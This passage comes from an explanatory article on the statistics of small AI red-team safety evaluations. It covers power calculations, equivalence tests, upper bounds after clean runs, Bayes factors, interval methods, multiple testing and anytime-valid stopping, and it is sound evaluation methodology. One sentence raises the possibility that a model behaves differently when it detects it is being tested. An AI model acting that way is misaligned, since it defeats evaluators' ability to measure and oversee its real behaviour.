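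A textbook shortcut for planning is to sum (alternative − standard)² / standard over the categories and divide 9.63 by the total. (The 9.63 is specific to three categories, a 5% level and 80% power.) For the second alternative, the total is 0.2125, which gives 46 runs. This is too few, since even 50 runs have a power of only 70%. The shortcut assumes that the counts have the same variance under both sets of probabilities, but the variance of harmful completions is 2.7 times as large at a rate of 15% as at 5%. The shortcut is therefore useful only for choosing a starting point for the exact calculation.

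If only harmful completions matter, a one-sided binomial test is simpler to plan. With 52 runs, a rule that fails a model for six or more harmful completions will catch a true harmful completion rate of 15% in 81% of evaluations. It will wrongly fail a model with a true rate of 5% less than 5% of the time.

Comparing two models on rare harms takes far more runs. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, gives that comparison 22.6% power.

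Some benchmarks now report their power. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, uses 45 observations for each paired comparison and reports the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power. Of its 270 McNemar tests, 136 were significant at the 5% level, and in 127 of those the observed difference was at least as large as this minimum. This gives only limited support for the sample size, because with so few observations only large observed differences are significant, so a benchmark that missed most real differences could show the same pattern.

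### Showing that a model meets the standard

A model that exactly meets the standard passes the ten-run test in 96% of evaluations, while one whose harmful completions have tripled passes in 75%. A pass is only 1.3 times as likely for the first model as for the second. Because the test puts the burden of proof on the red team, a small evaluation favours the developer.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the model's probabilities differ from the standard by at least a chosen margin. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the model is close to the standard. In 1954, J. L. Hodges and Erich Lehmann wrote about testing whether a hypothesis is approximately true. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (2026) applies the idea to two-way tables, and *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*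 (2023) uses a form of the bootstrap for a single set of counts. J. Frey's exact multinomial version, published in 2009, is a more natural choice for small samples.

Ten runs are too few for an equivalence test with any reasonable margin. Suppose the red team tolerates differences of less than ten percentage points in every category. The outcome (8, 2, 0) is as close to the expected counts as ten runs can get. But a model that refuses 75% of the time and partly complies 25% of the time, ten points more than expected, produces this outcome in 28% of evaluations. A test that accepted this outcome as proof of equivalence would wrongly pass that model far more than 5% of the time.

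A safety standard rarely calls for equivalence in both directions, because extra refusals are not a safety problem. A one-sided non-inferiority test checks only that the model is not much worse than the standard. The red team chooses a limit above the standard's 5% harmful-completion rate, say 15%, and the null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above this limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of harmful completions or fewer if the true rate were exactly 15%. If ten runs produce no harmful completions, the p-value is 0.85^10, or about 0.20, so even a perfect result in ten runs does not establish that the rate is below 15%.

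Nineteen runs without a harmful completion would be enough, because a model at the 15% limit would produce that result with probability 0.85^19, or 0.046. However, a model with a true rate of 5% has only a 38% chance of passing. A better plan uses 59 runs and allows up to four harmful completions. The chance of wrongly clearing a model at the 15% limit is then 4.7%, while a model at the standard's 5% passes 83% of the time.

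The limit is a judgment about acceptable risk. The red team has to set both the limit and the ordering of outcomes before seeing the counts.

### When there are no harmful completions

The ten-run example has two harmful completions, but many evaluations end with none. The observed rate is then zero, and the usual standard error, which depends on the observed rate, is zero as well. An exact upper bound is more informative. It is the highest true rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

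upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten clean runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model completes the harmful task in no more than 26% of runs, about five times what the standard allows. This upper bound falls to 14% for 20 clean runs, 5.8% for 50 and 3.0% for 100. A common approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of runs. Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. The rule works well for 100 runs but gives 30% for ten.

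For ten clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 26%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 31%, because that interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Both figures are correct, and a report should state which one it uses.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

A developer may already have good reason to think that its model is safe, and wants to know how much ten clean runs add. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses about the harm rate: an elevated rate u and an acceptable rate s. A clean result in n independent runs multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

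[(1 − u) / (1 − s)]^n

The numerator is the probability that a single run is clean if the model is unsafe, and the denominator is that probability if the model is safe. A factor near 1 means the result is almost equally likely in both cases, so it should barely change anyone's belief about whether the model is safe.

If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the elevated rate by 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still think the elevated rate 43% probable. The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 divide them by ten. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can support claims about frequent harms but not about very rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

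The table applies the formula to ten runs. The last column shows the factor when exactly one of the ten is a harmful completion.

| Acceptable rate | Elevated rate | No harmful completions | One harmful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.995 | 1.99 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 1.10 |

When a harm is rare and its elevated rate is twice the acceptable one, ten clean runs provide almost no evidence, while one harmful completion in ten nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate. At the rates in the standard, ten clean runs are stronger evidence than one harmful completion, because one in ten is unsurprising at 5%, 10% or 15% and so does little to distinguish those rates. Kaur shows that the harm rate at which the two results are equally strong evidence falls as the number of runs grows. When the elevated rate is twice the acceptable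 one, they are equally strong at an elevated rate of about 7% for ten runs and 0.13% for 520.

The required factor depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 0.01 or less. Reaching it takes 86 clean runs when comparing rates of 10% and 5%, and more than 9,000 when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

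All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the red team ran ten prompts five times each, with the within-prompt correlation of 0.4 used earlier, and saw no harmful completions. If the fifty runs were independent, this result would multiply the odds of a 10% rate against a 5% rate by 0.07. Under the Dirichlet-multinomial model, it multiplies them by 0.25, so it is weaker evidence against the 10% rate.

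Better attacks can achieve more than extra runs can. In Kaur's general version of the formula, u and s are the rates at which a procedure draws harmful output from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would reduce those odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and the real rates are difficult to measure. Kaur suggests testing the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but if the target model behaves differently when it detects a test, a failed attack would be less reassuring than the formula implies.

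### Intervals for each category

A confidence interval for each category shows the range of rates consistent with the counts. The table compares four kinds of 95% interval for the counts of 5, 3 and 2.

| Outcome category | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Clopper–Pearson, simultaneous | Dirichlet posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 23.7–76.3% | 18.7–81.3% | 14.4–85.6% | 21.1–72.3% |
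| Partial compliance | 10.8–60.3% | 6.7–65.2% | 4.4–71.2% | 9.9–57.2% |
| Harmful completion | 5.7–51.0% | 2.5–55.6% | 1.4–62.2% | 5.5–48.4% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test with 2.5% in each tail would not reject, so it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. This keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and prevents it from shrinking to a point when a category is empty.

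In the example, the Wilson interval for harmful completions excludes the standard's 5%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval includes it. With ten runs and a true rate of 5%, the Wilson interval excludes the true rate whenever two or more completions are harmful, so it contains that rate only 91.4% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports this behaviour for many rates and sample sizes. The Wilson interval's coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, was lowest, at 89%, for a rate of 95% and 11 observations. Coverage would be the same for a harmful-completion rate of 5% in an evaluation of that size. The coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval, a simple adjustment of the usual formula, never fell below 92.5%.

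Each of these intervals covers one category, so the chance that at least one of the three misses the true rate can be well above 5%. The simultaneous intervals in the table each have a confidence level of 98.3%, so all three contain the true rates at least 95% of the time. They are wider, but worth using if the report makes claims about all three rates. None of the Clopper–Pearson intervals excludes the standard, but the exact test still rejects it (p = 0.030) because the test combines departures in three categories that are unremarkable individually.

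A Bayesian analysis gives all three rates a joint distribution. It starts with a Dirichlet prior, described by one positive number per category, and adds the observed counts to these numbers. With the uniform prior (1, 1, 1), the posterior for the example is (6, 4, 3). The posterior mean harmful-completion rate is 3/13, or 23%, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% is 98%.

With ten runs, the prior can matter as much as the data. If there were no harmful completions, the uniform prior would give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 22%, fairly close to the exact 26%. A developer who expected the model to match its standard might instead choose the prior (8, 1.5, 0.5), which has the same weight as ten earlier runs with the expected counts. The upper bound would then be 9.5%. But this prior gives an upper bound of 19% before any runs, so the low bound depends heavily on the developer's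 assumption. A report that uses an informative prior should also show the result under a uniform one.

### The case for Bayesian intervals, and a reply

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with independent right-or-wrong answers. They drew 100 true accuracies and, for each, simulated 200 evaluations of each size. Bootstrap and central limit theorem intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, especially in the smallest samples. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. They recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this simple setting.

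They argue for Bayesian methods because the same approach extends to clustered questions, paired models and measures that are not simple averages, for which a good frequentist interval may not exist or may be hard to compute. For counts in several categories, they draw samples from the Dirichlet posterior and calculate the measure of interest for each sample, which takes a few lines of code.

As in the clustered simulations, the true accuracies came from the prior that the analysis assumed. This guarantees that 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average, so the checks with other distributions are better evidence. When the true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, the uniform prior made the intervals too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than making them too narrow. But coverage at a particular rate can still fall below 95%. With ten runs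 and a harmful-completion rate of 5%, the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has 91.4% coverage, the same as Wilson's.

Arawjo takes the frequentist side and judges methods partly by their worst-case performance. For single rates with 10 to 100 observations, Arawjo's simulations support Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one about equally, and Arawjo recommends Wilson's for consistency with the other methods in the package. The disagreement is sharper for two models tested on the same items. An interval by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster. The Bonett-Price interval's coverage was at least 90% in every simulated case.

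Both sides advise against the bootstrap and the central limit theorem in small samples. For a ten-run safety evaluation, the Clopper–Pearson interval is a sensible default despite its width, because understating the possible harmful-completion rate is worse than overstating it.

### Testing many harm areas

A red team usually tests for more than one kind of harm. Suppose it runs the ten-run test separately in 20 areas, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and the model meets the standard in all of them. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. Similarly, *SudoBench* reports 270 tests, which at the 5% level could produce about 13 significant results even if no real differences existed. It reports 136 significant results, so most of those differences are probably real, but a reader can't tell which ones are not.

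The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm then stays below 5%, but the power of the ten-run test against 50%, 30% and 20% drops from 67% to 24%. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

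When several models are evaluated on the same items, the tests are correlated and other methods lose less power. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons, or the Romano–Wolf procedure, which estimates the correlation by resampling. Romano–Wolf needs at least 30 items.

Planning fewer tests is often the most effective remedy. The red team can name one or two areas as decisive and use the others to find problems to investigate with new runs. The red team needs no correction if it uses non-inferiority tests and clears the model only when it passes in every area, since an unsafe model would have to pass the test in the area where it is unsafe. However, this rule can also reject good models. With the 59-run plan, a model that exactly meets the standard in 20 independent areas would pass all 20 only about 2% of the time.

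### Stopping when a harmful completion appears

Stopping as soon as a red team finds a harmful completion biases the estimated rate upward. If the true rate is 5% and the team always runs until the first harmful completion, the reported rate, one divided by the number of runs, averages 16%. The result is still valuable as proof that the failure can happen, and the team can report that without giving a rate.

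Repeated testing raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the team tests the number of harmful completions after every run and stops as soon as the one-sided p-value is 5% or less. A model with a true rate of 5% would then fail in 8.3% of ten-run evaluations, compared with 1.2% if the team tested once at the end. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, warn that a team that never stops checking is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

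The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and complete them all, regardless of the results so far. If runs are expensive, the team can instead use a test that lets it stop at any time. One such test works like a series of bets against the standard. The team starts with a stake of 1. After each run, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result if the harmful-completion rate is 15%, divided by its probability if the rate is 5%. A harmful completion therefore triples the stake, and any other outcome multiplies it by 0.85/0.95. If the true rate is 5%, the stake does not grow on average, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.85/0.95) = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the team can reject the standard as soon as the stake reaches 20.

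Three harmful completions in the first five runs would be enough, as would four in the first 16. Two harmful completions in ten runs would leave the stake at 3.7.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, do the same for all categories at once. Instead of betting on one alternative, they average over many with a Dirichlet prior. With a uniform prior on three categories, the stake after n runs with a refusals, b cases of partial compliance and c harmful completions is

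2 × a! b! c! / (n + 2)! ÷ (0.80^a × 0.15^b × 0.05^c)

For the counts of 5, 3 and 2, the stake is only 2.2. With twice as many runs in the same proportions, it would be 14.6, still below the 20 needed to reject. The exact test rejects after ten runs, so a test that can be stopped at any time needs considerably more runs. The choice of prior affects the power but not the false-alarm guarantee. With the developer's prior of (8, 1.5, 0.5), the stake after ten runs would be 1.0 instead of 2.2.

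The stake in this test is a Bayes factor, a ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that stopping rules leave Bayes factors unaffected only under specific conditions, although some Bayesians hold that this is true in general. The stopping rule does not affect the Bayes factor here because the standard fixes every category probability in advance.

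Zhou and colleagues extend the betting approach to red teams that choose each attack based on earlier results. Their null hypothesis is that the model performs well enough on every sufficiently common kind of input, and the auditor can bet against whichever kind the model seems to handle worst. In their experiments, this sometimes produced a firm conclusion after only 20 observations. If the auditor finds nothing, the result applies only to that auditor's search, and Zhou and colleagues warn against calling the model robust unless the search was strong enough to find a failure if one existed.

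### What to report

The Canadian government's guidance for evaluators, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks for enough information for others to understand and trust the results. Many developers provide less than that. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Kaur's proposed template has 22 fields, but a small categorical evaluation can manage with fewer:

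- the number of runs planned and completed, the number of different prompts, the attempts per prompt and the stopping rule
- the definition of each outcome category, who or what judged the runs, and the judge's known error rates
- the count in every category, including zeros
- the standard, when the red team fixed it, and the test, including its ordering and actual size
- the exact p-value, and the power against an alternative chosen before the runs
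- an interval for each category, with its method and confidence level, and the prior if it is Bayesian
- the number of harm areas and models tested, and any correction for multiple tests

The statistical results for the running example can be reported in three sentences: "In 10 planned runs, one per prompt, the model refused 5 times, partly complied 3 times and completed the harmful task twice. An exact multinomial test ordered by probability rejected the standard of 80%, 15% and 5% (p = 0.030, actual size 4.0%), with 25% power to detect a rise in harmful completions from 5% to 15% and a matching fall in refusals from 80% to 70%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the harmful-completion rate is 2.5% to 55.6%."
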